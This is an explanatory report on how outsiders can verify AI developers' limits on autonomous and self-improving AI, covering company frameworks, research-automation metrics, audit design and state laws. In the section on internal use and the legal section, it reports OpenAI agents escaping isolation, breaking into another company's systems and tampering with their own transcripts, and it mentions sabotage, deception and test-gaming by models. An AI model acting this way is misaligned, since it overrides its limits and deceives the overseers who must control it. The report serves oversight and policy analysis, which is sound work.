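# How outsiders can check whether AI developers keep limits on self-improving and autonomous systems

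## What developers have promised and what outsiders can see

Several companies that build advanced AI systems have published limits on their own work. Some of these limits concern autonomy, meaning what an AI system may do without human approval, such as choosing its goals, starting the training of a new model or obtaining money and computers. Others concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. People use that term for anything from ordinary AI help with research to a loop with no humans in it. Verification means gathering evidence that gives outsiders good reason to believe, or disbelieve, that a company is keeping such a limit.

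It is hard for outsiders to check whether developers keep these limits because the relevant conduct takes place inside the company, often on unreleased models, and the company holds most of the evidence. Financial auditors and arms inspectors have long faced similar problems, and proposals for checking AI developers borrow from both fields.

### What Microsoft has ruled out

Microsoft AI is the division that develops Microsoft's own "MAI" models. In November 2025 its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to build AI that would far exceed human performance in fields such as medicine while staying under human control. His announcement, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), ruled out "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". He has also told CNBC that Microsoft is not trying to create AI "that can set its own goals", according to Asianet Newsable's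 *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’*. On a podcast he called a system that improves itself, sets its own objectives and operates independently of human control "the anti-goal", according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*.

None of this amounts to a promise not to build self-improving AI. In his essay, Suleyman warns about systems that keep improving themselves, which people would have to contain and align "constantly, in perpetuity", but he made no pledge there against building them. The same day, he said in an interview for Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), adding, "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should." The most consistent reading is that he objects to self-improvement combined with independence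 from people. An outsider checking whether Microsoft uses AI to improve AI would therefore be checking a limit that Microsoft has not adopted.

In September 2026, Microsoft AI set out more detailed limits in its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which it opened to public consultation. Help Net Security, in *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), described the draft's "Human Control Requirements", which neither the businesses that run the models nor their users can override. A model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. It must stay within its authorised scope, and it may not start goals of its own, escalate its access, bypass restrictions, hide traces of its actions from human auditors or carry on working after its authorisation expires. The Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), reported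 that Microsoft also commits not to let models communicate in ways that people cannot readily understand, whether in their step-by-step reasoning or in messages to other AI systems. This is meant to let researchers or automated monitors follow what the models are doing.

These rules apply to models rather than to the company. A Microsoft researcher could authorise a model to help design its successor, and the model could do so while meeting every control requirement in that list. Microsoft has not trained its current models on the draft. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and to use that version in developing models from 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. If a current MAI model failed to stop when told to, that would be worrying, but it would not show that Microsoft had broken the code.

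Microsoft sets out its own commitments in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sorts the dangerous capabilities of its most advanced models into four levels of risk. A model that could fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour counts as "critical", the highest level. That rating leads to further review and mitigations rather than a ban, although Microsoft undertakes to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Microsoft also tracks "loss of control", its term for a model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. This capability is the closest to Suleyman's concerns, but Microsoft has set no thresholds for it and writes that it is still researching how to evaluate the risk and what level of it to accept.

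That gap affects how far outsiders can rely on the strongest statements. On 30 November 2026 Suleyman told Axios "if we can’t align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). With no published test, Microsoft itself decides whether a given model meets that condition.

Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, openly use AI to carry out part of their research under human supervision. Both promise safeguards when their models reach stated thresholds of capability, Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework. An outsider who found thousands of AI-run experiments in their records would therefore have found nothing improper. To check the promises, an outsider would need to establish how capable the models had become by a given date and whether the promised safeguards were working by then. Microsoft's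 framework has much the same structure, although its tone differs from that of Suleyman's essays.

### Why internal use hides the relevant facts

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. A developer can start using a model as soon as training has made it useful. Its engineers may have the model write code, run experiments, produce training data for the next model or grade other models' answers. All of these uses are relevant to limits on self-improvement.

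A developer also chooses when to release a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its system card, and released it in March 2023. For about seven months, only OpenAI and the people it gave access to could study the model. Developers normally publish a system card, which reports their tests of a model, when they release the model, so one that stays inside the company may never get a card. A card for a released model need not describe the version that the company's researchers use, which may have fewer restrictions and better tools.

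The fullest early treatment of the subject came from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception and loss of control in AI systems. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo, Girish Sastry and colleagues argued that developers will deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that governance of this stage was largely absent. They feared a loop in which a company uses its best model for AI research, then uses the better model that results to continue the research. Outsiders can roughly follow progress while it depends on public releases, but once the loop runs inside one company, capability may rise quickly with no release to mark the change. Stix and colleagues warned that a misaligned system could gain influence over the research that produces its successors, and that a company could accumulate great power without anyone outside noticing.

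Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their best models private. Rivals can see from a public model what is possible and learn from its outputs. Serving it to customers uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. If a model speeds up research enough, it may be worth more to its owner as a private tool than as a product. But developers also need revenue and like to display their progress, so these incentives do not prove that any particular company is holding back its best model for advantage. A company may also have good reasons to hold a model back. Keeping a dangerous model private may be what the company's critics want, but it also prevents the public from testing the model.

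In 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, with the help of an experimental version of Claude that the public cannot use, as TechRadar reported in *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’*. Other mathematicians can examine a proof once someone has written it up in readable form, but they cannot examine the model, find out how much of the work it did or learn what else Anthropic uses it for.

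The same article also reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got round the restrictions meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Fortune's coverage. Outsiders learned of this internal activity because it had damaged another company's systems, and they might have heard nothing if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network. The four-day gap suggests that OpenAI itself did not have a complete view of what its models were doing.

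### Who sees what

Microsoft's framework is detailed enough to show how unevenly a developer shares information. The table's middle column follows the framework, and the right-hand column lists what each party could still miss.

| Party | What it gets | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Information on a model's capabilities, limitations, evaluations and risk rating, limited to protect security and commercial secrets | Unreleased models and the records behind the rating |
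| Regulator | What regulation requires and what Microsoft considers appropriate, plus reports of some serious incidents | Activity that no reporting duty covers |
| Outside assessor | Access to a model through a programming interface, or a review of tests that Microsoft ran | Models and projects that Microsoft did not submit |
| Employee | Internal channels for raising concerns, with an anonymous option and a promise of protection from retaliation | Restricted work by other teams |
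| Senior management | Risk assessments before and after mitigation, with a recommendation on deployment | Whatever staff and monitoring systems failed to record |

Microsoft also provides for internal audit and board oversight. Microsoft experts who are independent of the team that developed the model decide whether to involve outside assessors. That separation is useful, but the company still selects both the assessors and the material they see. An assessor with only interface access can question a model for weeks without learning whether the company has a thousand copies of it working on training code. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and records, could learn this.

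Microsoft's security rules for high-risk models restrict access to the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, but make room for "core research". This is a sensible protection against theft. However, it allows even the most strictly handled models to be used for research, the activity that a limit on self-improvement would concern.

Suleyman acknowledged to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that coordination on safety between the leading developers would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. This would most help outsiders check promises that depend on capability, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. It would reveal less about a limit on autonomy, because two companies with equally capable models may give them very different permissions.

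### Testing, auditing and verifying

Testing a model, auditing a company and verifying a limit are different activities, though people often speak of them as one. The rule that a model must stop working when its authorisation expires shows how they differ.

An evaluator can test whether a model stops when its authorisation ends by giving it a long task and letting the authorisation lapse halfway. Microsoft plans similar evaluations. InfoCom reported that the first set covers 15 basic behaviours, which Microsoft breaks down into smaller traits that it can score. In one scenario, a system must stop a file transfer and must not undo the completed steps unless told to. The published examples are synthetic conversations that Microsoft generated with one of its own models, MAI-Thinking-1. Such tests show how one version of a model behaves in staged situations, and it may behave differently with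 other tools or over a longer task.

An auditor starts from a claim by the company, for instance that no agent worked beyond its authorisation between January and March. The auditor then compares it with non-public records: the authorisations that staff issued, the times at which agents acted, the alerts that monitoring systems raised and what managers did about them. A company can fail this audit because somebody configured the permissions wrongly, even if the model behaved well, and it can pass if its controls stopped every attempt by a badly behaved model.

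Verifying that a company is keeping the limit takes more than a clean test or a clean audit. The outsider also needs to know that the records cover all the agents the company ran, that the models tested are the ones in use, and that the examination covered every team and computing site. A clean test or audit is still evidence that the company is keeping the limit, and the evidence is stronger when the test or audit covers more of the company's activity.

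Suleyman distinguishes containment from alignment. According to NDTV Profit's summary of his argument, containment is the ability to set boundaries on a system, restrict its agency and enforce constraints, while alignment concerns whether the system reflects human values and acts in humanity's interest. Containment is easier to audit because permissions, network rules and shutdown procedures leave records, and nobody has a comparable record of a model's values.

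### Proving a negative

It is easier to show that a company has broken a promise not to build or run a certain kind of system than to show that it has kept it. One authentic log of an agent extending its own access would establish a breach, but no single document could establish that there had never been one.

Random sampling can miss rare breaches. Suppose an auditor draws *n* agent runs at random from a company's logs and finds no breach. If a fraction *p* of all runs were breaches, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A clean sample of 3,000 runs therefore puts the breach rate below about 0.1%. For a company that logs a million runs a month, that still allows up to about 1,000 breaches a month. Even one could matter if it started an unapproved training run. The calculation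 also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample and that the logs are complete.

A search that finds nothing can still be informative if it would probably have found a violation. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a prohibited project. If an inspection has a 50% chance of detecting such a project and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the outsider's estimate to about 11%. If greater access raises the chance of detection to 95%, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 1%, even if the inspectors are no more diligent.

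The chance of detection is hard to estimate, especially when a company might be concealing something. Inspectors can measure how often they find errors planted in records they already hold, but they have no such measure for a project whose records they have never seen.

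## Turning a promise into a claim that can be checked

An auditor testing the statement "we do not build self-improving AI" must first decide what would count as a breach. Developers and commentators define recursive self-improvement in several ways, so the same company can pass under one definition and fail under another.

### Why the bare promise cannot be audited

The broadest definition covers any AI help with building AI. The leading developers are all already in breach of a limit defined this way, so an audit would be short and reveal nothing new. AI generates half of the new code at Google, according to Alphabet figures cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports, from Anthropic's own figures, that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research and development. Suleyman has said openly that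 Microsoft is pursuing self-improvement.

Raj also gives the narrowest definition in common use, in which a model "fully autonomously builds its successor". Anthropic says that Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any area of research that it has measured, and perhaps no developer has a model that does. A company that promises not to let a model build its successor this way would therefore have to change almost nothing today. It could also keep the promise for years by leaving one person in the process with a token role.

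Other definitions fall between the two. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop of software improvements but don't require it to run without people. Thousands of engineers could take part in such a loop, so an auditor would have to decide how much AI must contribute for the loop to count. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, which covers the same announcement as Raj's article, describes recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI systems could "independently contribute" to creating more capable successors. An agent that found and fixed a bug in training code without supervision might meet that description, even if it were far from able to build a successor alone.

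To make a promise that outsiders can check, a company has to choose a point between the broadest and narrowest definitions and explain how anyone would know it had reached that point.

### Limits on design, capability and effect

A developer can set a limit on the design of its systems, the capability of its models, or the effect those models have on research.

A design limit rules out a kind of system or working arrangement, such as an agent that can start a training run by itself. An auditor can check compliance mostly from permissions and logs, before anything has gone wrong. But a company can comply even if AI does nearly all of the research, as long as people approve the required steps.

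A capability limit depends on what a model can do, whether or not the company uses that ability. Outside evaluators can test this if they have access to the model. But tests can miss abilities that better tools or prompts would bring out, and a good score may not carry over to real research. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside developers.

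An effect limit applies when research has sped up by a stated amount. This kind of limit comes closest to what worries people about self-improvement, but it is the hardest to check. The auditor needs a measure of progress, a past rate to compare it with, and evidence that AI caused the difference. The auditor also can measure the speed-up only after it has happened.

**Anthropic** has moved from capability towards effect. In March 2025 Anthropic set two thresholds for AI research, both worded as abilities: to fully automate entry-level research work, and to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in computing power combined with growth in how efficiently developers use it. By February 2026, as Chan and colleagues quote it, the policy referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The version now in force,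 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its threshold as two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to AI research.
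- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

To check this, an auditor would need several years of capability scores, including those of unreleased models, and records of growth in computing power and staff. The threshold depends heavily on which past rate is used as the reference. Suppose an index of capability rose by an average of 6 points a year before AI contributed much, but by 9 points a year during the best eighteen months. The threshold would be 18 points a year if eighteen months counts as "sustained", and could be as low as 12 if it does not. Internal forecasts are also relevant because of the word "expects". If Anthropic had assumed in its May planning documents that AI would double the rate, it would have met both conditions in May, whatever the scores were at the time.

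Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, and the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

**OpenAI** tracks "AI Self-improvement" in its Preparedness Framework. According to Chan and colleagues, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with a 2024 baseline. An auditor could look for trials in which researchers do similar tasks with and without the model. But the trials can't recreate the conditions of 2024, and researchers who have worked with AI for two years may no longer represent people working without it. In the framework's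 April 2025 version, the "Critical" level covers fully automated AI research. A model would reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained over several months. The first criterion is a capability limit and the second is an effect limit, so they require different evidence.

Giving every researcher an assistant does not speed up progress by a matching amount, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took this to mean staff working about 40 times as fast, and guessed in its reply, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that about five times as fast would be enough. If an auditor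 found staff working eight times as fast, the company would be past a limit of doubled progress on Redwood's estimate but far short of it on Anthropic's. An effect limit should therefore name the output it covers and depend as little as possible on converting one measure into another.

**Microsoft** uses capability limits for what it calls "advanced autonomy". Its framework gives four levels:

| Level | What the model can do | What remains open |
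|---|---|---|
| Low | A small number of basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour | How many tasks count as "a small number" |
| Medium | Software tasks worth a few hours of human labour, with human help when complex errors arise or the operating environment changes | How much help a model may need |
| High | A range of generalist tasks worth several days of human labour, including correcting complex errors; or "the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of expert humans" | Which tasks, and what success rate |
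| Critical | "Fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs", with major acceleration of AI research | What fraction, and how much acceleration |

The lower levels are fairly easy to test, since an evaluator can time people on a set of tasks and then give the same tasks to the model. It is much harder to show that a model could run a whole research pipeline, short of letting it do so. Microsoft calls these thresholds qualitative and defends them as flexible while assessment methods are still immature. It also lets assessors weigh factors outside the model, such as how much the model adds to what freely available models can already do. Two assessors could therefore agree on every test result and still rate the model differently. An audit of Microsoft's rating would need the test results and the reasons for any adjustment to them.

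### Fourteen ways to measure research automation

In 2026, Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed 14 metrics for tracking how much of AI research is automated and whether people can still oversee the work. Developers hold most of the data needed to calculate these metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
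| 1. Research evaluations | AI performance on tasks such as replicating papers or running machine-learning experiments | Developers and outside evaluators | Tests leave out the vague aims and long timescales of real research, and some answers may be in the training data |
| 2. Controlled comparisons | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams do on the same tasks | Whoever runs the trial | Results depend on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks |
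| 3. Oversight red-teaming | How often a company's controls catch an AI told to sabotage research | The developer's safety and security staff | Models may act differently in a sandbox, and the result says nothing about how often they would try unprompted |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendencies towards sabotage, deception or gaming of rewards | Developers and outside evaluators | Models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour |
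| 5. Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given score | Developers; outsiders can make partial estimates | Gains may come from better data or larger training runs and owe nothing to AI researchers |
| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' own reports of AI use and time saved | The developer | Answers are subjective, and people stop counting tasks that AI has taken over |
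| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | The people who make the decisions | Researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, directing AI and reviewing its work | The developer, through tracking software | Hours shift when priorities change, and software cannot see people thinking |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | The share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of review | Engineering and research teams | Companies define defects differently, and checks built for human errors may miss AI ones |
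| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research, with their severity | Monitoring staff | A low count may mean that the monitoring is poor |
| 11. Headcount and performance | The number and seniority of researchers and the spread of their output | Human resources; outsiders can use sites such as LinkedIn | Hiring can continue until AI removes the last task that needs people |
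| 12. Use of computing power | The split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Infrastructure teams; outsiders can estimate from spending | Customer demand can change the split |
| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | Finance staff | Chip prices and larger training runs also raise it |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI systems may do and which actions need approval | The teams that run the agents | Exceptions may be easy to get and approvals perfunctory |

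Permission lists and records of high-stakes decisions are most directly relevant to design limits, while research evaluations and controlled comparisons suit capability limits. For effect limits, the most useful of the 14 measures is compute efficiency, which doubles if a model reaches last year's score with half the computation. But compute efficiency doesn't show whether the best available score is rising. The computation needed to reach 50% on a benchmark could fall every year while the best available score stayed at 75%.

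Capital share can be misleading on its own. A company that spends $4 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80%. If chip prices rise by a quarter and nothing else changes, computing costs $5 billion and the share rises to about 83%, although AI is doing no more of the work. Combining metrics helps, because a rising capital share is better evidence of automation if internal agents are also using more computing power relative to customers. Chan and colleagues describe a more worrying combination, in which AI plays a growing part in high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work.

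Good benchmarks do not stay useful for long. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data. According to Anthropic, success rates were about 20% in 2024, and models saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Microsoft tries to avoid this problem in its early-warning tests by using only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. The benchmarks must then change as models improve, which makes results harder to compare from year to year.

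Progress may also speed up very unevenly as automation increases. AI could do almost every task in a laboratory while the pace of progress still depended on how quickly people chose research directions. If AI then took over that choice, progress could accelerate sharply even though most of the metrics barely changed. A company that set its limit at 95% automation might find that the danger came from automating the last few per cent.

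Chan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may struggle to verify figures that companies collect themselves. A developer that fears regulation has a reason to understate automation, and one that wants to impress customers may publish only its strong results. The researchers suggest that outside organisations collect some of the data under standard methods, and that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would help a government track the industry's pace of automation, but they would not show whether a particular company had kept its promise.

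### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has published a self-reported measure of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, introduced a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs, along with measurements of how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power.

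The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most for the published figures. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system would find a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. Epoch AI's scheme covers more than sixty research tasks in six groups, from deciding what to study to communicating the results, according to a summary by Envisioning.

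Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic found no work at AL5. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above by August, so at least 64% was at AL3.

Anthropic built the index from internal work records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. The line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directed the work, which written records may not show well. An engineer might correct an agent several times but post only the finished result on Slack, making the work look more independent than it was. Work that the AI did largely alone could also look more closely directed than it was if people discussed it at length.

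Claude is also rating work done by Claude, and Anthropic has acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work. If the rater mistakenly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the published figure would be about seven points too high. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole rise from February if the same rater scored both months in the same way, because it should have inflated the February figure too. That reasoning would not hold if the rater changed between the two months. Outside evaluators could test for this by keeping the same model as the rater and asking people who had not seen its ratings to score a random sample of the same records.

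The share of work that AI leads also depends on how the company counts that work. Suppose a laboratory records 100 pieces of work and AI leads 26 of them. If staff began to log separately 50 automated experiments that they had previously counted as part of larger projects, AI would lead 76 of 150 pieces, or 51%, even though nobody had changed how they worked. There is no standard counting method yet, so another developer's 26% could mean something quite different. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor these metrics, which would let people from outside the company look at the records behind them.

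Even an accurate index would not show whether Anthropic had reached its threshold, because the index measures the share of work that AI leads, while the threshold concerns the speed and cause of progress. Epoch AI cautions that classifying research tasks is not enough by itself to monitor or forecast automation.

### Rewriting a promise as testable statements

A company might make a promise like Suleyman's, that it will not build AI that improves itself and sets its own goals outside human control. The example statements below turn this promise into claims an auditor could test. They do not come from Microsoft, and a real company would have to justify its own numbers. FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, measures the size of a training run.

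| Statement | Record that would confirm it | Finding that would refute it | Easy way to comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named employee approves every training run above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP before it starts | Start times from the computing cluster, matched with signed approvals | A run that had no approval, or that began before its approval | Split a large run into several smaller ones |
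| No agent works for more than 24 hours unless a person reviews its work and renews its authorisation | Each agent's start and stop times, with dated renewals and the reviewer's notes | An agent still acting in the 25th hour without a renewal | Pass the unfinished task to a new agent and restart the clock |
| A named researcher approves every change to a successor model's training data, training objectives or restrictions | A version history that gives an approver for each change | A change in the finished model that nobody approved | Put hundreds of changes into one approval |
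| Every agent's task traces back to a written assignment from a person | The chain of instructions from the assignment to each agent | An agent working on a project that nobody assigned | Write assignments as broad as "improve the model" |
| No AI system can give itself or another system more access, computing power or money | A history of permissions and purchases, with the person behind each change | An increase that came from an account under an agent's control | Give agents very wide access at the start |
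| Staff can stop all research agents within ten minutes, and they test this every three months | Timings from each test, compared with a list of the agents then running | An agent still acting after ten minutes | Test a small cluster on a quiet day |

Developers can close several of these loopholes by choosing the right quantity to limit. The training limit should apply to the total computation used to produce a model, and the 24 hours should run from the start of the task, however many agents work on it. The total matters, for example, under Microsoft's framework, which calls for an early-warning assessment when fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Three rounds of fine-tuning at 30% each would use 90% of the original computation, but they would not trigger the assessment unless Microsoft added them together.

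Broad assignments are harder to check. An auditor could ask the company to state in each assignment what the agent should produce and what it must leave alone, then compare a sample of assignments with what the agents did. Some vagueness will remain because research often goes in directions nobody planned. To check the rule on access, the auditor would have to compare the written permissions with those the computer systems enforce.

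Human approval also takes time, and requiring too many approvals encourages rubber-stamping. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. If a tenth of them ran for more than a day, people would have to review about 3,000 agents daily. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 people working full time. A company that assigned three people to the task would either fall behind or approve work that nobody had read. It might do better to require human renewal only for agents that can affect training code, model weights or security controls, and to say so in the promise.

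The company also has to settle the scope before the audit begins. Its statements should cover every team, contractor and computing site involved in developing models, and give the date from which they apply. The company should specify whether a single breach makes the claim false or whether it promises only to keep breaches below a certain rate. It should also commit to a response to breaches, such as suspending the agents involved and telling the auditor within three days.

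All six statements could be true even if research ran at ten times its former speed, as long as people kept approving the work. A company that also wants to promise a limit on speed has to add a statement that specifies a measure of progress, a reference period, and what it will do when progress reaches the stated rate.

An auditor can test the approvals by choosing twenty changes to a successor model at random and asking the person who approved each one what it did and why it was acceptable. If the approvers can explain only three of them, humans have very little control over the changes, even though someone signed off on every one.

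## Legal duties to disclose and powers to inspect

A company that publishes testable statements can still turn an auditor away unless a contract or a law requires it to open its records. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on developers of the most advanced AI since 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the European Union's AI Act against these developers. The legislators were thinking mainly of catastrophic misuse and accidents, and wrote very little about AI systems that do AI research.

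A hypothetical example shows the gaps. A developer that earns $20 billion a year trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and never releases it. Thousands of copies of the model write training code and run experiments, the company's rate of progress doubles, and nobody is hurt.

### Which developers the state laws cover

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates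 had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so the law would apply to the hypothetical developer before its model was finished.

Illinois copied both thresholds, and New York amended its own law to bring it closer to California's.

Successful research automation could bring powerful models below a threshold based on computing power, because better software reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If the computation needed halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>26</sup> in two years, and the law would no longer cover it. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify which companies they cover, but it can only recommend that the legislature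 change them.

### What developers must disclose about internal use

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally, and how it manages the risk that an internal model gets round oversight. A developer owes a transparency report on an individual model only when it deploys that model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. The public would therefore learn the hypothetical developer's general policy on unreleased models, but not that its unreleased model exists.

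California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the Office in writing. The law does not empower the Office to demand the full assessment, question staff or visit the company. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office's annual report will contain only anonymised totals on safety incidents.

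Late amendments to the bill removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the act also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. Through such rules, the office might specify what developers' reports must contain, which California leaves largely to the companies.

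The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires summaries of internal-use assessments every three months and gives the state's emergency management agency some say over any other schedule.

### Catastrophic harm and self-improvement

All three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

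- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Self-improvement is not on the list. The hypothetical developer could multiply its rate of progress by ten without having to report the increase to the state. If it assessed the risk that the model might escape control and cause harm on that scale, it would have to send a summary, but the summary would not have to include the speed of research or the share that AI performs.

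SB 53 also sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. Loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much room the law leaves for argument. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were working on cybersecurity evaluations, and some of them tried to tamper with their own transcripts, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). OpenAI could argue that it had set up a hacking test and that the risk of a catastrophe had not materially increased. California's Attorney General could answer that the test was not designed to get the agents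 to deceive OpenAI, and that agents able to break into another company did show a material increase in risk.

If the incident qualified, the deadline would depend on the state. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, California's deadline of 15 days from discovery would fall on 4 August. Illinois will allow 72 hours from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so its deadline would fall on 23 July at the latest.

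A developer could make stricter limits legally enforceable by writing them into its framework. California and Illinois can both penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, or for making a materially false statement about whether it does. If a framework required a named employee to approve every large training run, an unapproved run would break state law. The risk of penalties gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer can also weaken its framework later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

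### Who checks the disclosures

California and New York still lack a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework, according to the law firm Akerman. Both require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a "self-described policy commitment". Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires annual independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

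The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, 2026). Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The auditor must examine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

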